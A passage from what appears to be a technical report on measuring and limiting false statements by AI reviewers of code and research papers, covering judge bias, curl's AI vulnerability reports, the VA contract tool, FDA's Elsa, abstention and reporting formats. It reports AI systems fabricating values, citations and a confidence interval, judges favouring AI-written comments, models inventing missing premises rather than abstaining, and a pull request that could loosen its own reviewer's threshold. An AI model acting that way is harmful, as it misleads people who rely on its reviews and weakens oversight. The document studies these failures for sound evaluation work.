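| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 4.2 |

Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than GPT-5.2 but lower recall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered far fewer human criticisms than its predecessor.

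The limit of five criticisms also lowers recall, since the papers had an average of ten human criticisms to recover. With a limit of fifteen, GPT-5.4 made 7.4 criticisms per paper. Its recall rose to 42.3% and its precision did not fall (95.5%), so at least for this model, the stricter limit had excluded good criticisms.

The precision figures need more caution. The AI judge gave GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, but the experts had found that only 60.0% of its criticisms met the same three standards. The figures are 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The judge and the experts rated different reviews, because the models had reviewed the papers again with a later version of the agent software. That is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap, so the judge probably scored too high. It also overrated some models more than others, so a tester can't correct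 the scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and even the ranking may partly reflect the judge's bias.

### Bias in AI judges

Before relying on an AI judge, Kim and colleagues had three models rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had already rated. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist in 87.9% of cases, slightly more often than the second scientist did. GPT-5.4 agreed in 82.0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81.5%.

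A judge that accepted every criticism would have agreed with the first scientist at least 81.8% of the time, because both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms. Overall accuracy that looks close to human performance is therefore weak evidence that a judge catches the bad criticisms, as it was with the feedback on student programs. The study allows separate counts for GPT-5.4, which accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected (36%) and rejected 41 of the 743 that both accepted (5.5%).

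Kim and colleagues concluded from these errors that GPT-5.4 held human comments to a stricter standard than AI ones. AI reviewers wrote 37% of all the criticisms but 10 of the 13 false ones that GPT-5.4 accepted. This is fairly strong evidence of leniency toward AI, although 13 cases is a small sample. The evidence for extra strictness toward humans is weaker. Humans wrote 63% of all the criticisms and 29 of the 41 sound ones that GPT-5.4 rejected (71%), a difference that could easily be chance.

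Individual cases suggest how the bias works. A human reviewer wrote that the main text did not refer to several figures. GPT-5.4 rejected the comment because the text cited each figure, but both scientists accepted it because the text never properly discussed them. An AI reviewer claimed that a statistical method was mathematically impossible and named the theoretical problem. GPT-5.4 accepted the claim, although the paper's method dealt with that problem. GPT-5.4 apparently gave comments credit for precise technical language even when they were wrong.

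The judge can also fabricate evidence. GPT-5.4 accepted Claude's false criticism of the air pollution study, citing inconsistent numbers and a confidence interval whose lower end was above its upper end. Kim and colleagues think GPT-5.4 made up the interval.

In most of the 41 wrong rejections, GPT-5.4, the judge, dismissed a whole criticism because something in the paper answered part of it. One human reviewer asked for the number of patients in every analysis, reported in a consistent place. The judge replied that the paper usually gave the number, but did not address the request for consistency. Splitting the comment into its separate claims would have shown that this request was unanswered.

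Some of these biases are easy to reduce. The tester can have all comments rewritten in the same plain style before the judge sees them, though someone then has to check that their meaning hasn't changed. Each comment should also go to the judge in a new conversation. When GPT-5.4 rated all the comments on a paper together, it decided that one reviewer was discussing the wrong paper and then dismissed that reviewer's relevant comments too. Adding more judges won't necessarily help, since the three models agreed with each other on significance in 85% to 89% of cases, but with the scientists in only 54% to 65%.

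### Checking the premises

Ryu and colleagues automated the splitting. They used reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR for 2021 to 2023, and people almost certainly wrote those reviews. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours rating 657 points from the reviews. The students found that 15.2% of the weaknesses were wrong or rested on a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the questions. An AI reviewer's error rate should therefore be compared with the human rate rather than with zero.

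The method turns a criticism into a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises that the reviewer left unstated:

1. A language model writes out the premises and the conclusion.
2. The model translates them into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, a premise is missing or badly stated, and the model tries again.
3. The model translates the result back into prose and checks that it still matches what the reviewer meant. If not, the model starts over, up to ten times in all.
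4. A person or a model rates each premise as true or false. One false premise is enough to make the criticism count as misinformed.

The logic program checks only that the premises lead to the conclusion. The last step checks whether the premises are true, and the eight models that Ryu and colleagues tested did only moderately well at it. They compared the models with the students using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and most models scored between 0.4 and 0.5. GPT-5's score of 0.48 could mean, for example, that it found 48% of the misinformed points and that 48% of the points it flagged were misinformed. That is far too unreliable for deleting comments automatically, but it might help a person decide which ones to check first.

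Rating premises worked better than rating whole criticisms. For criticisms that came with reasons, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.48 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.14 to 0.47. Part of this gain may arise because a criticism with four premises has four chances to fail, and F1 tends to rise when the target class is more common. But agreement on the original five-point scale also rose (Gemini's kappa went from 0.12 to 0.40), so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

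Criticisms given without reasons were the hardest to check. No model scored above 0.24 on them, and two scored zero. Over a third of the disagreements between models and students on these points arose because the criticism was a value judgment or had no stated reason. A tester can avoid much of this trouble by requiring the reviewer to give a reason and a source for every objection.

The models in this test were from 2024 and 2025 and did not use extended reasoning. They received the text and tables of each paper but no figures or appendices, so they could not confirm claims about an appendix. A current model with the complete paper might do considerably better. The students' ratings were also uncertain, with a typical agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

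### Using the authors' replies

Authors know their paper better than anyone and have a strong incentive to point out a reviewer's mistakes. When Ryu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies as well as the papers, its overall F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.50. The replies helped most with criticisms that included reasons, where the model could use them to find the relevant passage. On criticisms without reasons, F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.13, perhaps because the model accepted what the authors said.

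Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) used such replies on a much larger scale to build *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark of 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They wanted to compare AI reviews with human ones after removing the human criticisms that were wrong. Where an author rejected a criticism, or two reviewers contradicted each other, a language model used the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion, to decide who was right. They then removed any criticism it judged wrong.

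Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers and judged that the method had correctly settled 81.4% of the conflicts between reviewers, but only 66.8% of those between reviewers and authors. For conflicts with authors, the rate was 79.8% for accepted papers and 50.0% for rejected ones. A negative meta-review often gives no verdict on the point in dispute, and the students tended to side with the reviewer in such cases. Deng and colleagues report that 36.8% of reviews contained a criticism that an author had successfully disputed. This figure is only a rough guide, because the students disagreed with about a third of the reviewer-author decisions they checked.

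The benchmark's correctness score also measures agreement with human reviewers, which doesn't establish whether a comment is true. A GPT-5-Mini judge rates from 1 to 5 how well an AI comment matches the remaining human comments on the same aspect of the paper. GPT-5.2 scored 3.91, compared with 3.55 for a human reviewer. Deng and colleagues skip any aspect that no human commented on, so a reviewer is not penalized for raising additional aspects. But if the humans discussed only one experiment, a true and original criticism of another can still score badly.

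One result comes closer to a direct test for invented facts. The models received only the text of each paper, yet all of them commented on figures, each at a rate of less than one comment per 20 papers. Deng and colleagues treat these comments as hallucinations. Some may have been legitimate comments on a caption or on the paper's description of a figure, so someone has to read them. A tester can easily adapt this method by withholding a file and counting the comments written as if the reviewer had seen it.

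### False statements outside research

Reports from software projects and government agencies show that false statements by AI reviewers can reach people who have to act on them. They usually can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the true statements from the same system and journalists write about the failures that stand out.

#### Vulnerability reports to curl

curl is a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and servers, in more than twenty billion installations. From 2019, the project paid people who reported security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of reports, many of them written with AI, about vulnerabilities that did not exist. According to Agarwal, these drove the share of reports that the project could confirm below 5%. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the payments in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*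 (2026), and they stopped on January 31.

That 5% is not an error rate for AI, because people chose which reports to send, the chance of a reward encouraged them to send doubtful ones, and nobody knows which reports involved AI. Stenberg added a form that asked reporters to declare AI use, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN.

A rate from one year can become useless in the next. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now used AI, that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI. The payments had ended and the models had improved at almost the same time, so the figures can't establish which caused the change.

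Two later batches of findings are more informative, because each came from a known system and the curl team checked every item. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team found that one was real, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described.

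In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security problems, sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg lists the results:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. Most of its errors therefore came from overstating the severity of real problems. The 11% figure also partly reflects the team's standards, since curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a minor vulnerability.

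The completely wrong finding was a contradiction. The scanner described correct code in curl as unsafe and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Even the accurate findings took a lot of time. The reports were long, most of the proposed patches needed further work, and no user had ever run into most of the bugs. These results come from one heavily examined program, where the easy flaws were fixed long ago, so another project might see very different proportions.

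#### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In June 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported on an AI tool for finding contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, wrote the tool. It gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and had the model decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it.

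The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen of them. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said nobody should simply run the code and do what it recommended. The department's press secretary defended its contract review as a sensible precedent.

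The wrong values are clear fabrications, because the department's records show what a contract is worth. The "munchable" labels are harder to judge, because someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether it needs a service, and a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong price. The cancellations don't show the tool's error rate, since officials may have had other reasons for them. Measuring it would require drawing contracts at random from the whole set, including those the tool did not mark, and having informed staff judge them without seeing the tool's answers.

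#### The FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help its staff read and summarize documents, including those they use to review drugs and medical devices. The next month, CNN reported that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies and misrepresented real ones. CNN's sources were three FDA employees and documents it had seen.

The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate. Neither reply contradicts the employees' account, and making Elsa optional does not protect anyone who relies on a false citation without checking it.

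The report doesn't show that a false citation affected any decision about a drug, and three employees' experiences can't establish how common such citations were. The agency could measure this with fairly little work by saving every reference Elsa gave over a few weeks and having someone try to find each one. That person would also have to read the relevant passage in each reference that exists, because a real study with a false summary would otherwise pass the check.

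## Deciding when the reviewer should speak, abstain or stay silent

A comment can be true and still waste the reader's time. Most of the problems OSS-Scanner reported to curl were real, but few were serious, and curl's team had to work through them all. A team that uses an AI reviewer therefore has to decide which findings are worth reporting and what the reviewer should write when it finds nothing or can't tell.

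### The threshold for a comment

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes a code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want it to report a finding only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost. In shorter symbols than theirs, the value of a comment is

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *S* is the cost it saves if it is right, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the harm of a false alarm. The reader pays *V* either way, because nobody knows whether the finding is right until someone has checked it.

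If silence has a value of zero, a comment is worth making when the expression is positive, which means when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose a finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10, for example because the developer starts rewriting correct code.

| Time saved if the finding is right | Threshold for *p* | Average value of a finding that is 80% likely to be right |
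|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.21 | 41 minutes gained |
| 20 minutes | 0.5 | 9 minutes gained |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 3 minutes lost |

At a threshold of 1, reporting a finding has no net benefit even when the reviewer is certain it is correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

*S* is the time that the comment saves, not the severity of the bug. If the project's tests would catch a serious bug ten minutes later anyway, the comment saves ten minutes. A reviewer that overstates *S* will also speak too often. Reporting a finding with a 30% chance of being right gains 6 minutes on average if a correct finding saves an hour, but loses 6 minutes on average if it saves only 20 minutes. OSS-Scanner's main fault, overstating the severity of real bugs, is an error of this kind.

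The reviewer can lower the thresholds by making its findings easier to check. If attaching a test that fails on the submitted code cuts *V* from 5 minutes to 1, the three thresholds fall to 0.16, 0.37 and 0.73.

The formula works less well for rare disasters. If a team would lose 50 hours to a security flaw, the threshold is 0.5%, so the reviewer should report a suspicion that has only a 1% chance of being right. One such comment may well be worth 15 minutes of someone's time. But 99 out of 100 would be false alarms, and few developers would still be reading carefully by the end. *F* is fixed in the formula, but in practice it grows with the number of false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer. A team could deal with this by limiting the number of comments per review as well as setting a threshold.

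### Abstention as a third choice

The same reasoning appears in Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis in 1970 of machines that recognize characters. Such a machine can reject a character it can't read with confidence, so that someone else can deal with it. If a correct answer costs *C*, an error costs *E* and a rejection costs *R*, the machine should answer when the probability that it is right exceeds

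(*E* − *R*) / (*E* − *C*).

OpenAI's formula is a special case of Chow's rule. An error costs *V* + *F*, a correct comment costs *V* − *S* (usually negative, because the comment saves time), and silence costs nothing. Putting these costs into the rule gives (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*) again.

When Chow's machine rejects a character, someone knows that it still needs reading, but a code reviewer's silence about a doubtful line leaves no sign of the doubt. Chow's rejection is therefore closer to abstention than to silence, and a reviewer that can abstain has a third option besides speaking and staying silent.

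Suppose the reviewer can also abstain by writing, "I can't tell whether this loop ends if the server never answers." The developer needs 8 minutes to check this instead of 5, because there is less to go on, but it does no further harm if the loop is fine. For a bug that would waste an hour, the abstention is worth 60*p* − 8 minutes and a definite claim is worth 70*p* − 15. Silence is then best below a probability of about 0.13, abstention between 0.13 and 0.7, and a claim above 0.7. Without the option to abstain, the reviewer would have claimed a bug at any probability above 0.21. Abstaining can therefore turn many doubtful claims into questions, although a reviewer that asked a dozen per change would soon become a burden too.

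### When the model's confidence is wrong

These thresholds are useful only if *p* is well calibrated, so that about 70% of the findings given a probability of 70% turn out to be right. Suppose a reviewer gives every finding 90%, but only 40% are right. For bugs that would each waste 20 minutes, its probabilities imply that a comment saves 12 minutes on average, when it actually loses 3. A reviewer that gives 40% to findings that are right 90% of the time would stay silent and miss that average saving of 12 minutes per finding.

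Good calibration is not enough either. A reviewer that gives every finding 40% confidence, and is right 40% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But the team can't use that confidence to tell good findings from bad ones, so for any given kind of bug, it can only publish all the findings or none.

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models hedged unprompted. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so discarding every hedged answer would still leave about three quarters of the errors. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a question left out what it referred to, the models usually either asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to such questions stated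 an assumption or mentioned the gap.

A team can estimate *p* from measured results instead of the model's confidence. If people have checked a few hundred past findings, the share that was right in each category is a reasonable estimate for the next finding in that category. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 67% of the flags about mathematics on clean machine-learning papers were false, so at most a third were right. Using the figures in the first table, such a flag is worth raising if it could save an hour, but not if it could save only 20 minutes. The estimate has to come from the kind of work the team does, and it goes out of date when the model changes.

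### Why models guess

Most research on why models answer when they should abstain concerns factual questions rather than reviews. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, which has two parts, one for each stage of training.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. To write only true statements, it would have to tell them from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at that task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help the model tell true from false. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. An AI reviewer faces a similar problem with an internal company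 rule it has never seen.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model knows 60 of the 100 answers on a test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will average 64 points and 36 errors if it guesses, compared with 60 points and no errors if it abstains. Developers who choose the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

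Tests of AI reviewers can create the same incentive. If a test counts only the planted errors that a reviewer finds, as Litvak's did, another guess can raise the score but never lower it. A yes-or-no test such as Jin and Chen's doesn't let the reviewer answer "I can't tell".

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than *t* likely to be right. At a target of 0.5 an error loses 1 point, and at 0.9 it loses 9. This is the same as the rule for comments when checking takes no effort.

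#### A test with stated penalties

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores per question without the safeguard and then with it.

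| Model | Errors cost nothing, no scoring rule stated | Errors cost 1 point, but the model isn't told | Errors cost 1 point, and the model is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of the questions. But its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the safeguard, and GPT-5's score under the same penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

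However, stating a strict target did not make the models reliable. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. Many teams give a reviewer an instruction like "only report bugs you are 90% sure of". On this evidence, such an instruction probably makes the reviewer more cautious, but the reviewer's comments could still be right far less than 90% of the time.

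#### Objections and later evidence

Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns a higher expected score than abstaining, but it's unclear how much of the guessing this incentive causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues (2025) name two causes: the model can't retrieve the fact, and training rewards it for answering anyway. They ran no experiment to separate the two. The later test shows that a useful safeguard looks bad when judged by accuracy, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for that reason.

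Models have also improved even though most benchmarks still grade answers as right or wrong. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues for giving credit for abstention and considers new benchmarks necessary but not sufficient. Ravikumar also acknowledges that training for honesty has narrowed the gap. The knowledge test *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalize abstention. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 67 out of 100 on the current version, which has fewer easy questions.

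Models still guess, though. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. That share is only 4% for two Gemini 4 models and 8% for the small model LFM3-1.7B. Even a model that can answer few questions can achieve a low rate by declining almost all the others. The most accurate model is not the one least likely to guess, so a team choosing a reviewer needs both figures.

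Kalai and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that users rarely say how bad an error would be. This matters less for an AI reviewer than for a chatbot, because a team can specify this once in the reviewer's instructions. A more serious difficulty for reviews is that some comments don't fit "correct", "wrong" or "I don't know". For example, a reviewer may know that a function is slow but not whether its speed matters to anyone.

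### Whether reasoning training helps

Training a model to reason at length before it answers can make it less likely to abstain when it lacks information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary fact, and others rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training. Two models with reasoning training abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. Allowing them more reasoning generally made the problem worse. Instructing the models to abstain when appropriate helped but did not solve the problem.

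An average over two pairs of models is weak evidence, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions.

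The reasoning models often noticed that the question lacked information, typically within the first quarter of their reasoning, but carried on. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a model recognizes that a premise is missing, invents one, and answers with confidence. It attributes this to training that uses solvable problems and rewards only correct final answers, so the model learns to always produce an answer.

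Reasoning training can also help if the reward is different. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average in several small models, shortened their reasoning by 44%, and left their ability to answer intact. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on code or research papers.

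*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) describes how a model can stop learning to answer when the rewards are fixed at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Early in training, most of its answers to hard questions are wrong, so it learns that abstaining is safer. Most of this research used small open models, so a team has to test a current commercial reviewer directly to find out how it will behave.

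### Asking for a weakness that is not there

One such test exists for reviews of research papers. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ActReview, a reviewer that looks for one kind of weakness at a time. It receives a paper and a label such as "missing theoretical justification", and should return "None" if the paper has no such weakness.

To test abstention, Ma and colleagues paired papers with weakness labels that no human reviewer had raised. GPT-5.4 then read each full paper and removed every pair where the weakness was present or uncertain, which left 360 pairs with unsupported labels. For comparison, the researchers used 1,000 pairs in which a human reviewer had raised the weakness. All the models had the same instruction to abstain when appropriate.

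| Reviewer | Claimed a weakness under an unsupported label | Abstained on an unsupported label | Wrongly abstained on a supported label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 87.8% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.6% | 31.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.3% | 39.7% | 3.3% |
| ActReview, before reinforcement learning | 28.6% | 71.4% | 3.8% |
| ActReview, final version | 21.7% | 78.3% | 4.6% |

When a label was unsupported, GPT-5.1 was more than twice as likely to claim a weakness as to abstain. ActReview did much better, even though none of its training examples had "None" as the right answer. Its prompts included the rule about abstaining, and in the last stage of training it got no reward for claims that invented content or belonged under another label. Training a reviewer to support its claims may also teach it when to abstain.

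ActReview's remaining errors would still be a nuisance in practice. Suppose a paper has weaknesses under four of the 17 labels, and a team runs the reviewer once for each label. At these rates, GPT-5.1 would claim about 13 weaknesses, nine of them unsupported. ActReview would claim six or seven, about three of them unsupported.

Some of the apparent inventions may be real weaknesses. One of the researchers checked 29 of the 360 pairs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 27. At that rate of disagreement, about 25 of the 360 would be doubtful, far too few to explain GPT-5.1's result. The test was too easy in one respect, because the researchers preferred labels from categories that no reviewer had raised. A reviewer might find it harder to reject a label that closely resembles a real weakness.

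A reviewer could also have a low rate of wrong abstentions and still make mistakes, because any claim under a supported label counted as an answer, even a mistaken one. In a separate check of 175 outputs per model, human annotators found technical errors in 28.0% of ActReview's outputs and 29.1% of GPT-5.1's. ActReview had learned to comment less often when there was nothing to find, but its comments were hardly more accurate than GPT-5.1's. It was also more likely to present one possible revision as the only acceptable one (17.1% compared with 5.7%).

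Any team can run a similar test by asking its reviewer to find a security flaw in code that has none, or to check a claim without the file that would settle it. Repeating the request with the flaw or the file in place shows whether the reviewer can tell the difference or simply abstains a lot.

### What products choose

OpenAI saw the trade-off between speaking and staying silent in CriticGPT, a model it introduced in 2024 to criticize code. Settings that made CriticGPT catch more bugs also made it report more bugs that didn't exist. Trębacz and colleagues write that this work shaped the Codex reviewer, but that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

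Codex's reviewer trades some recall for higher precision by design. Teams can change this balance, from reporting only critical and certain problems to reporting as much as possible. They can set it for the whole project or for one part, so that the reviewer comments more on payment code than on an experiment. These settings need protection because a pull request that edits the reviewer's instructions could also raise the threshold for reporting problems in its own review.

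Changing the reviewer's threshold for speaking only trades missed bugs against false alarms, but better evidence can reduce both. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. They also found that a larger computing budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms.

The right threshold depends on who receives the findings. OpenAI also uses automatic checks while training models to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks in that setting. This fits the formula, because *V* is close to zero and a false alarm does little harm when no person has to read the finding. With *V* at 0, *F* at 1 minute and *S* at 20 minutes, the threshold is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a developer in the earlier example. If a team sends such a checker's output straight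 to its developers, they will get too many doubtful findings.

GitHub made a similar choice for Copilot, under the motto "Silence is better than noise." Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, and it averages about 5.1 comments per review. The Codex reviewer makes no comment on 64% of the pull requests that Codex itself wrote. These figures come from different code, so they don't show which reviewer has the higher threshold for commenting or which threshold is better.

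Neither company says how many of the silent reviews were of changes with a bug. To find out whether 29% is too much silence, GitHub would have to have people look for bugs in a random sample of the changes that got silent reviews. The motto is true of findings below the threshold, but not of every doubtful finding. In the first example, the team loses 20 minutes on average when the reviewer stays silent about a finding with an even chance of saving an hour.

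### What silence can mean

A review without comments can have at least four causes. The reviewer may have examined the change and found nothing, never opened the relevant file, been unable to decide whether there was a problem, or found something but withheld it because it was below the threshold for commenting. The reader can't tell which of these happened. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

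A reviewer that stays silent on changes it did not examine can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. It examines half of the changes properly and catches 70% of their bugs, but in the other half it never opens the relevant file. Of the 930 changes on which it stays silent, 130, or 14%, have a bug. If it had marked the changes it did not examine, the team would know that the risk was still 20% for those and only 7% for the examined changes on which it stayed silent, and could spend its time on the unexamined ones.

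Four short phrases can keep these cases apart, provided that the reviewer always uses them in the same way.

| Wording | What the reviewer should mean by it | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Nothing definite | Nothing, because any of the four causes is possible |
| No issues found | It examined a named part for named kinds of problem and has nothing to report | The risk is lower, by an amount that depends on the detection rate |
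| Not checked | It did not examine this part | The risk is unchanged, and someone else has to look |
| Unable to judge | It examined this part but lacked something that it names | Someone else has to decide, and knows what is missing |

"No issues found" needs the most care, because it is a factual claim about the reviewer's own work and can be fabricated. If the reviewer has withheld minor findings, it should instead write "no issues above the threshold" and say how many it withheld.

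A reviewer that answers "unable to judge" should explain why. The requirement may be missing, the answer may depend on events after the model's training, or the choice may be the author's to make. Ravikumar separates such abstention from refusal on policy grounds. A reviewer that refuses to analyze code because it resembles an attack should say so, since a person with the right permissions could then do the check. He also treats partial answers as a separate case. A reviewer that has confirmed that a formula is correct, but not that the data suit it, should say what it has and hasn't confirmed.

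### A report that states what was examined

The reviewer can put these phrases into a short table at the top of its review. For a change to a program that takes payments, it might look like this:

| Part of the change | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Finding: never ends if the server gives no waiting time | Attached test fails on the submitted code |
| Rounding of amounts | No issues found | Read the function and ran its 14 tests |
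| Database update | Not checked | File not opened |
| Daily limit on retries | Unable to judge | The payment provider's contract is not in the repository |

The report should list above the table the code version, the reference date, the threshold and the number of findings withheld. For a research paper, the rows could be the main claims, statistics, citations and supplements.

A program should fill in as much of the last column as possible from the agent's log rather than from the model's own account. In the tests described earlier, Claude Code never opened the cited papers, and the Codex agent often ran its own fix instead of the code under review. The program can compare the list of changed files with the files the agent opened, and mark any it didn't open "not checked". The log is better evidence that a check did not happen than that it did, because the model may not have examined an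 opened file carefully.

If the reviewer also gives a verdict, it should cover only the parts the reviewer has checked. In the example, even after the author fixes the loop, the reviewer should not approve the whole change, because nobody has looked at the database update and the retry limit is still unresolved. This is especially important on GitHub when Copilot's approval counts toward the approvals required to merge a change.

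## Checking findings before anyone sees them

An agent's log can show that the reviewer opened a file, but not that its comments on the file are true. A team can check each finding before a developer or author reads it, and drop those that fail. Anthropic's code reviewer, for instance, includes such a step. The table lists four checks, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it removes | What it leaves |
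|---|---|---|
| Run the code or its tests | Contradictions and invented bugs that concern what a program does | False endorsements, and claims that no test covers |
| Compute or look up the fact | Invented versions, files, references and sums | Contradictions over judgment, and praise that states no false fact |
| Ask a second model to refute the finding | Some contradictions and fabrications of any kind | Mistakes that both models make, and false endorsements if it sees only objections |
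| Require a quotation from the source | Invented passages | Misreadings, false claims that something is missing, and most contradictions and false endorsements |

### Running the code

Jin and Chen's filter, mentioned earlier, applies only when a reviewer has rejected a program and proposed a corrected version. It runs both programs on the task's tests and on extra inputs, which GPT-4o writes from the task description and its examples. It then uses the results, and not the reviewer's explanation, to decide whether the objection stands.

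| Submitted program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Drop the objection, because the fix changes nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Drop the objection, because the fix would break the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the objection |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the original tests and let the reviewer judge again, up to twice; keep the objection if this settles nothing |

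Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the reviewer objects that it returns the wrong answer when every number is negative. If the function and the fix both return −2 for the list [−5, −2], and agree on all the other inputs, the filter drops the objection. If the function returns 0 and the fix returns −2, the filter keeps the objection.

Jin and Chen tried the filter on their five models with the long prompt. The table shows the averages.

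| Programs | Correct programs rejected: before → after | Buggy programs accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
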